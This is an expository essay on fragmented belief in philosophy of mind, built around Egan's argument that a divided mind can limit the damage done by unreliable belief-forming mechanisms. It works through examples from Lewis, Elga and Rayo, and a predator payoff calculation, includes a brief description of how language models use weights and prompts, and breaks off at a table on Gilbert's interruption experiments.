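# When a divided mind is a good design: fragmented belief in limited agents and trained networks

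## What does it mean to say that a mind's beliefs are fragmented?

In the philosophy of mind, a person's beliefs are fragmented if the person has several bodies of information, called fragments, that guide different behaviour in different circumstances. The fragments may differ or even contradict one another. On the ordinary picture, by contrast, each person has one body of beliefs and draws on it whatever they are doing. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the idea of fragmentation in the early 1980s, partly because it let them describe someone with inconsistent beliefs as having several pictures of the world, each internally consistent.

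In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Andy Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, argued that some ways of forming beliefs make a divided mind better than a unified one, even for an agent with processing power to spare. He was opposing the view that fragmentation is a defect, excusable only because human beings can hold so little in mind at a time. His claim is hard to assess without knowing what it means for a mind to be divided, and philosophers who accept fragmentation disagree about that.

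### One map for everything

Many of the tools philosophers use to represent belief are based on a unified model, in which one body of beliefs guides all of a person's deliberate behaviour, though they represent that body in different ways.

A theorist can model a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The set contains every world the person has not ruled out, and the person believes a claim when it is true in all of them. Another option is a credence function, which assigns each claim a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the person is of it. The function is coherent if the numbers obey the laws of probability. A third option is a set of claims that is consistent and also closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows logically from its members.

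Whichever object the theorist picks, a unified model assigns each person exactly one at a time. The person's beliefs are all "always on", as Egan puts it in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021). If we need the belief that the trains are running to explain why someone walks to the station, that belief must also help explain whatever else they deliberately do on the way. Reflexes and other automatic responses don't count, since nobody explains them by what the person believes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and a unified model gives each person a single map. The map can change as the person learns things, so the clearest trouble for the model comes from what someone is disposed to do at a single time.

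The best-known objection to these models is that they imply people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Suppose someone believes P and also believes that if P then Q. Both claims are true in every world in their set, and Q is true in any world where both are true, so the person counts as believing Q. The same reasoning extends to every other consequence of their beliefs, including mathematical theorems that nobody has proved. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and many of them adopted fragmentation to solve it. Egan thinks this understates the value of fragmentation. He argues that unification is itself harmful, and uses three kinds of case to show it.

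### Lucille, the power cut and the streets of Princeton

Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. If you ask her the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she will hesitate and then say she doesn't know. But if you ask her whether the youngest child's name was Gretl, she will say "Yes, of course", even though both questions require the same information.

Before anyone has asked Lucille anything, there is no single credence we could give her in the claim that the child's name was Gretl that would explain both of her responses. A high credence would explain her confident yes but not her blank, and a low one, with the rest of her confidence spread over other names, would explain only the blank. A credence of 0.5 is worse, since it predicts hesitation both times. Representing her beliefs as a set of worlds or a set of claims does no better, because the information is still either present or absent.

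Someone might object that Lucille has no belief about the name until the second question, which contains it, gives her one. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, consider this objection for a similar case. Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H, but he can't produce her name when given the apartment number. Someone who says he acquires the belief only on hearing the right question has to explain why he answers so quickly. If they say nothing about him beforehand explains it, they leave his memories out of his state of mind. If they say he had a stored memory that becomes a belief when the right prompt arrives, they still have to list which prompts bring up which memories, and so concede that his access to information depends on the prompt. Elga and Rayo compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which has the same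 entries sorted by number. The two hold the same information, but early computer hackers prized the reverse phone book and had no use for the ordinary one.

A friend from graduate school assured Egan that the story of the power cut is true. Someone is watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the electricity fails. They decide to check their email instead, walk upstairs and switch on the computer, and nothing happens. They know that the power is out, that a power cut affects the whole house and that the computer needs power. If someone asked them on the stairs whether the computer needs electricity, they would say "Yeah, duh". Yet walking upstairs to check email is deliberate, goal-directed behaviour, and the belief that explains it is that the computer will probably work.

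So ignorance differs from failing to use what one knows, although the two look alike on the stairs. Afterwards, an ignorant person would be puzzled, while this person slaps their forehead. A unified model can't represent this difference, because it treats every belief a person has as already in use.

The third case comes from Lewis himself, who reported in his 1982 essay *Logic for Equivocators* that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan describes how a person who held them might behave.

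| Where Lewis is | Which way he points when asked for north | The map that would explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On Nassau Street | At right angles to the street | Street and tracks both run east–west |
| On the train | Along the tracks | Street and tracks both run north–south |

Wherever he is, he will also say that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he will walk at right angles to one in order to reach the other.

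The most important step in Egan's case is his argument that it doesn't help much to keep a single body of belief and drop the demand that it be consistent. A theorist could do this by putting all three claims into one set, by allowing credence functions that break the laws of probability, or by admitting "impossible worlds" in which contradictions are true. But Lewis doesn't act like a man convinced that Princeton is geometrically impossible. It isn't even clear what such a man would do, though he might pick directions at random or read up on exotic geometries. Lewis instead behaves in one place as if he had a sensible map, and in another as if he had a different sensible map that conflicts with the first.

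Elga and Rayo make the same point with two imaginary witnesses. The first confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but when she works with a sketch artist she confidently produces a fat, beardless face. The second does the reverse, picking beardless men from line-ups and producing a bearded face with the sketch artist. We could say of both witnesses that they believe the culprit had a beard and believe that he didn't, or that they are confused about the beard. Yet they would do opposite things in the same line-up. A list of their contradictory beliefs therefore leaves out which belief guides each witness in which situation.

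### An atlas, and an index to it

The fragmentationist therefore gives Lewis two consistent bodies of belief. In a line that Egan quotes, Lewis wrote that the whole stock of someone's beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Seth Yalcin adapts Ramsey's metaphor and compares belief to an atlas that people steer by one page at a time. The street and the tracks are parallel on both of Lewis's pages, which is why that belief affects everything he does, but their compass directions differ from page to page.

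A collection of pages is not enough to describe a fragmented mind. A man who used the east–west page on the train and the north–south page on Nassau Street would have the same atlas as Lewis but would point in different directions. So Egan pairs each body of information with a specification of the behaviour it guides. The specification has to mention kinds of behaviour as well as circumstances, because two fragments can be active at the same place and time. Egan takes an example from Stalnaker about a chess player, whom Egan calls Ron. Ron plays expert chess while giving sincere but terrible advice to the people at the next board. One fragment guides his play and another guides what he says.

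Elga and Rayo have a tidy format for this, which they call an access table. Each row pairs a choice situation, such as "asked for a name, given an apartment number", with the information available to the person in that situation. Put a credence function in every row and the standard theory of rational choice carries over with one change. In choice situation *c*, a rational agent picks the act *a* that maximises

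Σ Cr_c(w) · U(a, w),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, U(a, w) is the value to the agent of doing *a* in world *w*, and Cr_c(w) is the credence that row *c* gives to *w*. In the orthodox rule Cr has no subscript, because there is only one credence function to use.

Because of that subscript, the rule grades a choice by the information the agent actually brings to it, as Egan (2021) points out in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*. By that standard, the person who goes upstairs during the power cut does nothing wrong, because trying the computer is sensible given the information in use. The problem is that the needed information wasn't in that row. Judging whether a mind is well designed requires asking which information ought to be available for which choices, and maximising within a row can't settle that.

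Egan then adds a third element, the evidence that each fragment responds to. If every new piece of evidence reached every fragment, the fragments would grow steadily more alike until little of the division was left. It would also be hard to explain how Lucille came to be divided about Gretl in the first place, since she learned the name once, from one film. So some updates must reach some fragments and miss others. On Egan's telling, news of the power cut reached the fragment containing "no power, no television" and missed the one containing "no power, no computer". Retractions can also miss some fragments. A person who learns that a piece of evidence was bogus may drop the belief it supported but keep conclusions drawn from that belief.

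A full description of a fragment gives its content, the behaviour it guides and the evidence that changes it. Which evidence changes a fragment is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect what anyone does at a given moment, but it strongly affects whether a division lasts and how far a mistake can spread.

### Is a fragment anything more than a description of behaviour?

If a theorist can switch fragments between situations as finely as they like, some assignment of fragments will match any behaviour. Egan acknowledges that this makes the model too easy to fit, in his comments on Elga and Rayo and in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, where he calls finding suitable constraints an open and urgent problem.

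In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that fragmentationists face a fatal problem in explaining how beliefs guide action. He uses a variant of Lewis's case, in which a man called Magellan has incompatible beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street. On the classical view, people act as if what they believe were true. Magellan is a counterexample, since he acts on some of his beliefs at some times and on others at other times. Fragmentationists instead propose that if you believe something, you will be disposed to act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But as far as Norby can tell, a fragment is active when it is guiding behaviour, and it guides behaviour when the person is disposed to act as if its contents were true. The proposal then amounts to the tautology that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as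 if it is true.

Norby considers two replies the fragmentationist could make. The first is to specify the conditions under which beliefs come into use. Psychologists know a fair amount about these. People retrieve a memory more readily if they have used it recently, if they have rehearsed it often, or if they have a cue (someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may manage it when given the letters "Sal"). But then those conditions provide the predictions, and Norby thinks fragments add nothing. The second is to make the weaker claim that someone who believes a thing will act on it in some circumstances or other. This is too weak to distinguish belief from other attitudes. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, I may talk as though the tooth were gold to keep the conversation moving, even though I know it isn't. This attitude, which Stalnaker calls acceptance,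 guides behaviour in some circumstances but isn't belief.

Norby also doubts that psychologists will find anything in the mind that corresponds to fragments. A picture of an octopus may call up what someone knows about octopuses but nothing they know about spiders, even if the same memory system stores both. Fragments that follow patterns of use would then not match the divisions that psychologists have evidence for. Murez's *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes the resulting dilemma, in which both fragments and the related notion of mental files threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

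Elga and Rayo reply by limiting how finely the rows of a table may be divided. The rows should be fine enough to account for as much as possible of what the person is rationally disposed to do, but coarse enough that the table remains a reasonably systematic description. "Asked for a name, given an apartment number" is an acceptable row because it covers questions that nobody has yet asked Jack, and his answers could prove it wrong. "Asked about 23-H by a man in a hat on a Tuesday" is too fine. Elga and Rayo take no position on the underlying mechanism. Two creatures with completely different brains could share an access table, much as they could share a credence in rain.

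Their view also offers a response to the gold-tooth problem, though they don't present it as an answer to Norby. They hold that a person believes something when that person's table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily associate with the belief, so having the information in one row is not sufficient. Going along with a friend's remark for half a minute falls well short of that. They leave vague how much behaviour is enough, which seems fair, given how vague the ordinary notion of belief is.

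*The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) instead ties fragments to storage, treating each one as a separately accessible data structure in the mind. On this account, the mind opens a new fragment in new surroundings and stores what the person learns there under a heading for the place. It later searches for fragments by heading. If no heading matches, it tries other salient features of the scene, then the most recently used fragment, then the largest. So someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert should recall its meaning faster after a reminder of Bar Bert. The mind normally updates one fragment at a time. A contradiction within a fragment triggers revision, but one between fragments can persist indefinitely.

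These rules may well be false (Bendaña and Mandelbaum call them speculative), but they aren't trivial, which is enough to block Norby's substitution. "Active" now means that a search has opened the data structure, which is different from guiding behaviour. The rule about contradictions also can't be replaced by a list of retrieval cues, because it concerns what happens to two beliefs once they are stored together. However, Egan suspects that fragments indexed by surroundings can't handle Ron, who uses two in one room. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also concede in a footnote that they have no idea what evidence would distinguish badly organised information from well-organised information that is badly searched. They treat two databases, only one of which is accessible at a time, as much the same as one database that is only ever half accessible.

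A claim about good design needs some reply of this sort. If "fragmented" merely summarises what a person does, then "this mind does better because it is fragmented" means only that the mind does better because it behaves as it does. For the claim to have more content than that, division must be something a mind could have or lack, and it must affect what happens when new information arrives. How much structure that takes depends on the supposed benefit. If the benefit is that storage and search take fewer resources, the mind must actually have stores and search them, so we need something like Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account. If the benefit is that a false belief misguides less of the agent's behaviour and leads to fewer false conclusions, an access table might be enough, provided it includes Egan's third element. An observer could then check whether a mistake introduced in one row later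 appears in the others, without knowing how the mind stores it.

### What there is to divide in a language model

The difference between storing information and using it is easy to see in a language model, the kind of neural network behind systems such as ChatGPT. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. What it does with a given text depends on its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it calculates output from input. Training sets the weights by running through an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting them slightly so that the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning changes the weights again through further training on a smaller, chosen body of material,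 such as examples of helpful answers or documents about a new subject. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies when the model is in use. It ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the output that follows, so a fact stated in one conversation is missing from the next unless someone, or some connected software, supplies it again. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, and that text becomes part of the input for everything they write after it.

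## Why does Egan think a divided mind can be better than a unified one?

Egan's damage-control argument is that people can't help forming some false beliefs, for example because their eyes mislead them or because they habitually trust what they hear. So they may do better with a divided mind, in which each such belief affects only a little of what they think and do.

Egan's argument differs from the argument that people divide their beliefs because they can't hold them all in mind at once, though the two are easy to confuse. The abstract of *Seeing and believing* calls Egan's reasons for division "independent of the limitations on our available processing power". A bigger memory or a faster brain wouldn't make an unreliable mechanism reliable. Norby's *Against fragmentation* begins by citing Egan's 2008 paper among theories that divide belief in ways that reflect our cognitive limitations.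 That isn't exactly wrong, since an unreliable mechanism is a limitation too.

Egan makes two claims in the abstract. The first is that belief-forming mechanisms, including perceptual systems, could be built in ways that make a fragmented mind better than a unified one. We can test that with simple arithmetic. The second is that some human mechanisms are built this way, which is a question for psychologists.

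### The argument in steps

Egan restated the argument briefly in 2021. Combined with the 2008 abstract, the restatement gives roughly this:

1. Some of an agent's belief-forming mechanisms sometimes produce false beliefs.
2. The agent can't refuse what these mechanisms produce, or cut its confidence down to what the evidence warrants.
3. In a unified mind, every belief is available to every inference and guides every deliberate action. A false belief therefore leads to other false beliefs and misdirects behaviour of all kinds.
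4. In a fragmented mind, the false belief can sit in one fragment, where few inferences use it and little behaviour depends on it. Another fragment can go on holding what the evidence supports.
5. A unified mind without the false belief would be better still, but this agent can't have one.
6. So the best state open to this agent may be a fragmented one.

Memory, speed and computation don't appear in any of these steps. The clause about confidence in step 2 isn't in Egan's own summary, but the argument depends on it.

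It is easy to underrate the harm a false belief can do through inference. Suppose a walker mistakes a stick for a snake. Her guidebook says there are no snakes on this hill, so she concludes that it is unreliable and stops trusting what it says about which streams are safe to drink from. If she later forgets the stick, she may still distrust the guidebook. If the snake belief were quarantined, it could still make her jump without affecting her opinion of the guidebook.

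Step 2 is the most contentious. Elga and Rayo summarise Egan's suggestion as concerning perceptual mechanisms that are imperfectly reliable but produce immediate belief in certain circumstances. But seeing something may not be a way of believing it. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has measured them, and most philosophers would say the person no longer believes they are unequal. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that perceptual experience is partly made up of full-blown beliefs. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, notes that philosophers often treat this theory as obsolete, particularly because people can know that an illusion is an illusion. A fragmentationist can defend Reid by saying that the person has both beliefs about the lines, in different fragments. If Reid was wrong, Egan's argument loses perception as an example, though it might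 still apply to what people are told.

In his 2021 formulation, Egan denies only that a unified state is more rational than a fragmented one for every person and every body of evidence. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and he gives one he calls easy. In it, the evidence strongly supports P. One person is unified and believes that P is false. Another is divided, believing P in one fragment and suspending judgement in the other. The divided person responds better to the evidence.

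That refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that division itself does any good. The two people differ in what they believe as well as in whether they are divided, and a unified person who believed P would do better than either. The cases Egan had in mind in 2008 avoid this problem because the agent can't get into the good unified state. His claim therefore depends on which states an agent can get into, which depends on how its mechanisms work.

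### A shape in the grass

In a footnote, Egan credits the philosopher Kim Sterelny with the point that it can be better to act on the belief that a predator is nearby even when the evidence favours there being none, because a false alarm does far less harm than missing a real predator. We can use made-up numbers to see how this bears on division.

Someone sees a shape in long grass, and there is a 0.1 probability that it is a predator. They have two decisions to make. Running away gains 100 if it is a predator and costs 1 if it isn't. Replanning their life around it, by moving camp and giving up the nearest stream, gains 10 if it is a predator and costs 5 if it isn't. Doing nothing scores 0 either way. The expected scores are:

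- Running away: 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1
- Replanning: 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

Now suppose that this agent's beliefs are all-or-nothing, so that it either treats the shape as a predator or doesn't.

| Where the agent believes there is a predator | Runs away? | Replans? | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everywhere | Yes | Yes | 5.6 |
| Nowhere | No | No | 0 |
| Only in the fragment that guides flight | Yes | No | 9.1 |
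| Only in the fragment that guides planning | No | Yes | −3.5 |

An agent that is divided in the right way scores higher than either unified agent. An agent that is divided in the wrong way, shown in the last row, scores lower than both. If chance decided which of the two fragments got the belief, the average score would be 2.8, half of what the agent gets by believing everywhere. So a defence of division has to explain why the divisions would be in useful places.

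Division helps because the two decisions require different amounts of evidence. The asymmetry between false alarms and false all-clears isn't enough by itself, since if every decision were like running away, it would be best to believe in the predator for all purposes. If an act gains G when the belief is true and loses C when it is false, it is worth doing when the probability of the belief is above C/(G + C). This threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01, for running away and 1/3 for replanning. An all-or-nothing agent benefits from division only when the probability falls between the two. At 0.5, replanning has an expected net gain of 2.5, so the agent should believe in the predator for both decisions. At 0.005, even running away isn't worth it, so the agent should believe for neither.

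Inference can add to the harm. Suppose the agent draws further conclusions from the predator belief, and these lead it into three decisions as bad as replanning, instead of one. If it believes everywhere, its total is then 9.1 − 10.5 = −1.4, so it would have done better to ignore the shape. The agent that believes only for the purpose of flight still scores 9.1. A mind that infers more from its beliefs therefore has more to gain from quarantine, as long as some of those beliefs are unreliable and it can't correct them.

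### One number would do as well

This example is a weak argument for division, because a unified agent with a credence of 0.1 also scores 9.1. Using a single body of beliefs, it works out that running away is worth it and replanning isn't. This agent is calibrated, meaning that the claims to which it gives credence 0.1 turn out to be true about one time in ten. Dividing its beliefs could not improve its score, since it already chooses the act with the highest expected value in each decision.

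So the damage-control argument works only if the mechanism produces something other than a calibrated credence. This could be outright belief, as in the table, or a credence that is far too high. Suppose the agent sees the shape and forms a credence of 0.9. It will calculate that replanning is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 and replan, although the true value is still −3.5.

Quarantine, by contrast, works even when nobody knows the right credence. The planning fragment makes the same decision at any credence below a third as it would at 0.1, and the flight fragment can have any credence above 0.01. A designer who knew only that the mechanism raised many false alarms, and that fleeing from a false alarm does little harm, could still put the division in the right place.

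If an agent with unlimited processing power could correct the credence by thinking about it, extra power would remove the reason to be divided, and Egan would be wrong to say that his reasons are independent of processing power. His argument therefore needs mechanisms that keep producing their beliefs whatever the agent works out. Vision seems to be partly like this, since knowing that two lines are equal doesn't stop them looking unequal. On the damage-control argument, then, division should stay useful as an agent's reasoning improves, as long as that reasoning can't change what its sources of belief produce.

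### Trusting the source less

The natural alternative is to discount beliefs from unreliable sources, which Egan himself has recommended. Egan and Elga (2005) argue in *I can't believe I'm stupid* that people who learn that one of their faculties is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth very well, should hold the beliefs it produces less strongly and make them less resilient. How far to go depends on how unreliable the faculty is and how good the competing sources are. If the faculty is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to get things positively wrong, the only stable response is to suspend judgement. If a faculty that is usually wrong leads me to believe P, I have a reason to disbelieve P. But if the same faculty then leads me to disbelieve P, I have a reason to believe it again.

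In the predator example, discounting gets a unified mind the full 9.1, provided the person knows that one alarm in ten is real and can set their confidence to match. Suspending judgement is less helpful for an agent with all-or-nothing beliefs. If it doesn't act on claims it has suspended judgement about, it stays where it is and scores 0.

But a person has to suspect a source to discount it. Davies and Egan (2013), in *Delusion*, discuss Capgras delusion, where the person doesn't. People with this delusion are convinced that someone close to them, often a spouse, has been replaced by an impostor. Seeing a loved one's face normally produces a response in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating and heart rate. Some brain injuries seem to break the connection between recognising a face and this response, so a man can recognise his wife's face without having the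 usual response. Max Coltheart and colleagues suggested that his mind then reasons, unconsciously, about why the response is missing.

Davies and Egan suppose that it compares two hypotheses, that the woman is his wife and that she is a stranger. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. In their example, the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of his wife, because the woman looks and sounds like her. If the missing response is 1,000 times more probable with a stranger, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of a stranger, a probability of about 0.91. If it is only 10 times more probable, the odds fall to 10 to 1 but still favour his wife.

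On Coltheart's account, the man reaches the false belief rationally. Davies and Egan point out that the example leaves out other possible explanations. It also leaves out damage to his own brain, the explanation he would need in order to discount the evidence. More processing power wouldn't help him if he never thought of that possibility. An existing division in his mind could limit the harm even if he didn't know anything was wrong.

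### Taking the belief back

An agent could also accept a belief at first and give it up later. Davies and Egan observe that people often do this, believing what they see or are told before realising that it was an illusion or that the speaker was unreliable. Suppose the agent runs from the shape in the grass, then looks back from a safe distance to see what it was, which lowers its total by *c*. If it replans only when there is a predator, it gains another 0.1 × 10 = 1. Its total is then 10.1 − *c*, which is better than quarantine's 9.1 whenever *c* is less than 1.

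This assumes that the agent can undo everything the belief led to, but people who drop a discredited claim may keep the conclusions they drew from it. Suppose that after a false alarm there is a probability *r* that the agent gives up the belief but still moves camp. Its total falls by 0.9 × 5 × *r*, or 4.5*r*. Even if looking takes nothing off the total, the agent does worse than under quarantine once *r* exceeds about 0.22.

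A unified agent also has no reason to look back if it believes outright that there is a predator, because it already expects to see one. It might still discover a mistake by accident. A divided agent has a planning fragment that is still in doubt. At a credence of 0.1, that fragment would find a perfect check worth up to 1. If the alarm controls only flight until the check is done, the agent scores 10.1 − *c* and has no bad conclusions to clear up. So the best policy in this example is to quarantine the alarm until after the check, then use retraction.

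Retraction can also take continuing effort. Davies and Egan quote HS, a patient who had recovered from anosognosia, in which people don't recognise that a limb is paralysed. HS knew that he couldn't get up and walk but sometimes felt that he could, and said he had to tell himself, "no I can't". When an interviewer asked whether he believed he could do it, he said he believed the exact opposite and only had a feeling, which counts against reading this as a belief that kept coming back. If the mechanism produces feelings that people can decline to believe, they can resist them with some self-control and don't need a divided mind.

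### A fence also keeps corrections out

The strongest worry about quarantine is that it protects false beliefs. In a unified mind, a false belief is tested against everything else the person knows. If someone runs from the same rock every day because the fragment that guides flight still represents it as a predator, they lose 1 a day. An agent that used the false belief in all its planning, replanned once and learned the truth the next morning would have lost 6 in total. By the seventh day, the divided agent has lost more.

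Egan's model allows an answer, since a fragment could receive information from everywhere and still have little influence on the rest of the mind. This would let the fragment be corrected while keeping its errors from spreading. In the waiting room example above, the flight fragment needs to receive the result of the check, and this arrangement allows that.

Human minds may not have barriers like that. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right that the mind normally updates one fragment at a time, whatever stops the alarm from influencing planning also stops the planner's evidence from reaching the alarm.

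Egan himself has linked division to lasting errors. Theorists often explain delusions by two faults, one that gives the person the strange idea and another that stops them from rejecting it. Davies and Egan argue that theorists have compared deluded people with an ideal believer, when normal belief systems are divided, and that this division could be part of why a delusion persists. Rivadulla (2020) objects that because Davies and Egan keep the Bayesian rules for forming and revising beliefs, they can't explain both why the delusion persists and why the person's behaviour is inconsistent. She prefers a fragmented model without those rules. On either account, division limits the damage from a bizarre belief but may also make the belief hard to change.

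### Is the quarantined state a belief?

A critic could accept the arithmetic but deny that it is about belief. Perhaps the agent that runs away without replanning has one unified set of beliefs, according to which there is probably no predator, and also an alarm reflex. That agent would also score 9.1, and it would not count against unified models, because they already set reflexes aside.

This is close to Norby's complaint that a state which guides behaviour in only some circumstances is hard to tell apart from mere acceptance. Norby allows that fragmentationists might be able to distinguish the two by their causes. The quarantined belief does differ from acceptance in this way, since people choose to play along with a friend's mistake but don't choose to see a predator. But a reflex isn't chosen either, and Norby thinks a theory that appeals to causes still leaves out the difference in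 what the states do.

A better reply is to look at how the person reacts. If they only flinch at the shape, we have no reason to credit them with a belief. If they choose a route that the predator can't follow, pick up the children on the way and shout a warning, they are using the information that there is a predator to work out what to do, which is what beliefs are for. The more strictly a state is quarantined, the less it looks like a belief, so the damage-control argument applies to belief only when the quarantined state can guide flexible, deliberate action within its own area.

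Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't think the word "belief" matters much. They invite readers who reserve it for states that people endorse on reflection to read "information" instead, and the questions about how a mind should organise that information remain. Egan's argument would still work after that change, but it would conflict with fewer of the claims that defenders of the unified model want to make.

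### Beliefs nobody can live by

Egan also thinks division might be rational when a belief undermines practical deliberation. For example, a philosophy class might convince you that there is no free will, that there are no reasons for anything, or that nothing causes anything. You can't keep such a belief in mind and still function. Egan suggests, though only as a "maybe", that you could keep both the philosophical belief and your ordinary ones, and let the first guide what you say in the seminar room and the others guide how you play billiards afterwards.

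This case looks like the predator example, but the philosophical belief that has to be confined might be the better supported of the two. In the predator example, quarantine confined the badly supported belief and let the well-supported one guide most behaviour. Egan had suggested that if the evidence supports a claim, it is better for the claim to be available for more purposes, and he credits Carolina Flores with pointing out that the sceptical beliefs look like a counterexample. The division is justified because acting on the belief would do harm, which can happen even if the belief is true.

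It also isn't clear that someone in this position needs to be divided. Suppose they gave credence 0.7 to there being no reasons for anything and 0.3 to there being some. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter what they do, so they lose nothing by acting on the possibility that some things do. A unified agent could think like this and play billiards as usual. This reply works less well for scepticism about induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone who doubts induction can't say which act would be best if their doubts were right, and has little basis for planning. Egan's claim is about people who can't hold the belief in mind and still function, which is a psychological limit, though a different one from running out of memory or time.

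### Useful, rational and selected for

Division can be useful without being rational, and it can be both without having been selected for. Defences of division often conflate being useful, being rational and being selected for.

The predator example shows that an agent with certain mechanisms and certain things at stake will, on average, do better if it is divided. This is a point about usefulness, and errors that aren't divided can be useful too. Egan mentions that it might be best for someone to be too optimistic about their own abilities in much of what they do, in which case it would be useful for an ill-supported belief to spread widely.

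Rationality could mean doing what best serves one's aims or believing what one's evidence supports. In 2021 Egan said it wasn't obvious which of the two is at issue when we evaluate patterns of fragmentation, and his own arguments use both. Quarantine has the practical benefit of keeping an error from misdirecting behaviour, and the epistemic benefit of leaving in place a fragment that fits the evidence. The epistemic benefit is hard to measure. Other things being equal, a mind does better if its well-supported beliefs are widely available and its false ones aren't. But we can't measure that by counting fragments, because one fragment may guide most of what a person does and another almost nothing, and Egan sees no straightforward way to compare the sizes of the areas they guide. The payoffs in the predator example made a comparison possible, but only of usefulness.

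There is also less theory about how divided minds should reason than there is for unified ones. Philosophers have worked out in detail how a single credence function should change with new evidence. It should conditionalise, which means replacing the credence in each claim with the prior credence in that claim given the evidence. It isn't clear that a divided person should do this in every fragment, and doing so with a quarantined belief would undo the quarantine. When people notice that two of their fragments conflict, Egan thinks it is pretty good to compare the evidence and remove the belief with less support, and very bad to infer everything, as classical logic permits from a contradiction. But if they can't help forming the belief, it will keep coming back, and they may do better to contain it.

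Egan listed only a few writers who had addressed these normative questions, among them Christopher Cherniak, Seth Yalcin and Borgoni (2021), in *Rationality in Fragmented Belief Systems*. Yalcin's model of belief suggests one reason to doubt that a mind should ideally be unified. As Elga and Rayo describe it, a person believes something only relative to a question. The person in the power cut would then have an answer to "Why has the television gone off?" and none yet to "Will the computer work?" If so, we can't criticise someone just for not using their answer to one question when they consider another. We would have to say which questions they should have connected, and why.

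Bendaña (2024), who helped develop the storage theory, raises a harder problem. In *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, he argues that the norms of rationality can't both be impersonal and apply between fragments. Roughly, impersonal norms take no account of whose beliefs they are. Two fragments of one person would then be in much the same position as two people who disagree, and nobody is irrational merely because someone else believes the opposite. But if no norms apply between fragments, Bendaña points out, it can't be irrational to be fragmented, however inconsistent the fragments are and however idealised the agent is. Yet he also finds some norms between fragments compelling.

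If there are no norms between fragments, then even an agent with unlimited processing power can be divided without being irrational, as Egan claims, but damage control isn't the reason, since a mind divided for no purpose would be just as rational. If there are such norms, a quarantined mind breaks at least one of them, and Egan has to argue that the benefit is worth it or that the norm doesn't bind someone who can't comply. The second reply seems to suit him better, since his agents can't simply stop forming the false beliefs. But it makes their division excusable, and he set out to show that division could be more than an excusable defect. He can still say that division is the best state open to them.

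The fact that division limits damage doesn't show that human minds are divided for that reason. The divisions might be a by-product of the way memory works, and happen to help. Even if natural selection acted on the problem, it could have solved it in other ways, such as by making the mechanism more accurate or its output easier to doubt. The payoffs in the predator example suggest why it might not have made the alarm more accurate. The agent loses 100 for a missed predator and 1 for a false alarm, so an alarm that went off less readily could easily do worse. Selection would then favour keeping an alarm that is usually wrong, together with something that stops the rest of the mind from taking it too seriously. Giving the alarm's output a low credence would do that as well as fencing it off, so the case for division depends on whether human mechanisms produce beliefs that people can't refuse.

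## Do people form beliefs in the unreliable way the argument requires?

Egan's argument is about people who can't help forming certain beliefs. The psychological hypothesis that would help him most is automatic acceptance, which says that everyone believes each claim they understand, including lies and advertisements, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Such people would constantly form false beliefs before they had a chance to check them.

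### Two libraries

Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, so doubt always comes second. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, illustrated the difference with a library that holds mostly nonfiction. The librarian could put a red label on every novel and a blue one on everything else, or she could label only the novels, which is much less work. But then a novel she hasn't read yet looks just like nonfiction.

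A Cartesian mind labels both true and false claims, so it can tell when it hasn't assessed one. A Spinozan mind labels only false claims, so it treats an unassessed claim as true. Both give the same answers once they have assessed everything they've read, so an experimenter has to interrupt them partway through to tell them apart. Interruption should make a Cartesian mind less sure about both true and false claims. It should make a Spinozan mind mistake false claims for true ones more often, but not true claims for false ones.

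*Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum 2013) defends a strong version of Spinoza's view, on which people cannot entertain a thought without believing it. Belief comes in degrees on this account, and entertaining a claim raises a person's credence at least to the level at which beliefs generally affect behaviour. Mandelbaum leaves the exact level to be settled by experiment. He distinguishes accepting a claim, which is a reflex, from endorsing it, which is a conscious choice. Someone can therefore sincerely deny a claim and still believe it, and Mandelbaum expects people to believe many contradictions.

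### Interrupting the librarian

In the first experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning Hopi words, which were actually nonsense. A screen showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. On most trials, the word "true" or "false" followed. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button quickly. Later the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

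In the second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned which of the men were really happy and which were pretending. The interruption was a tone that they had to classify as high or low.

| Percentage identified correctly | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
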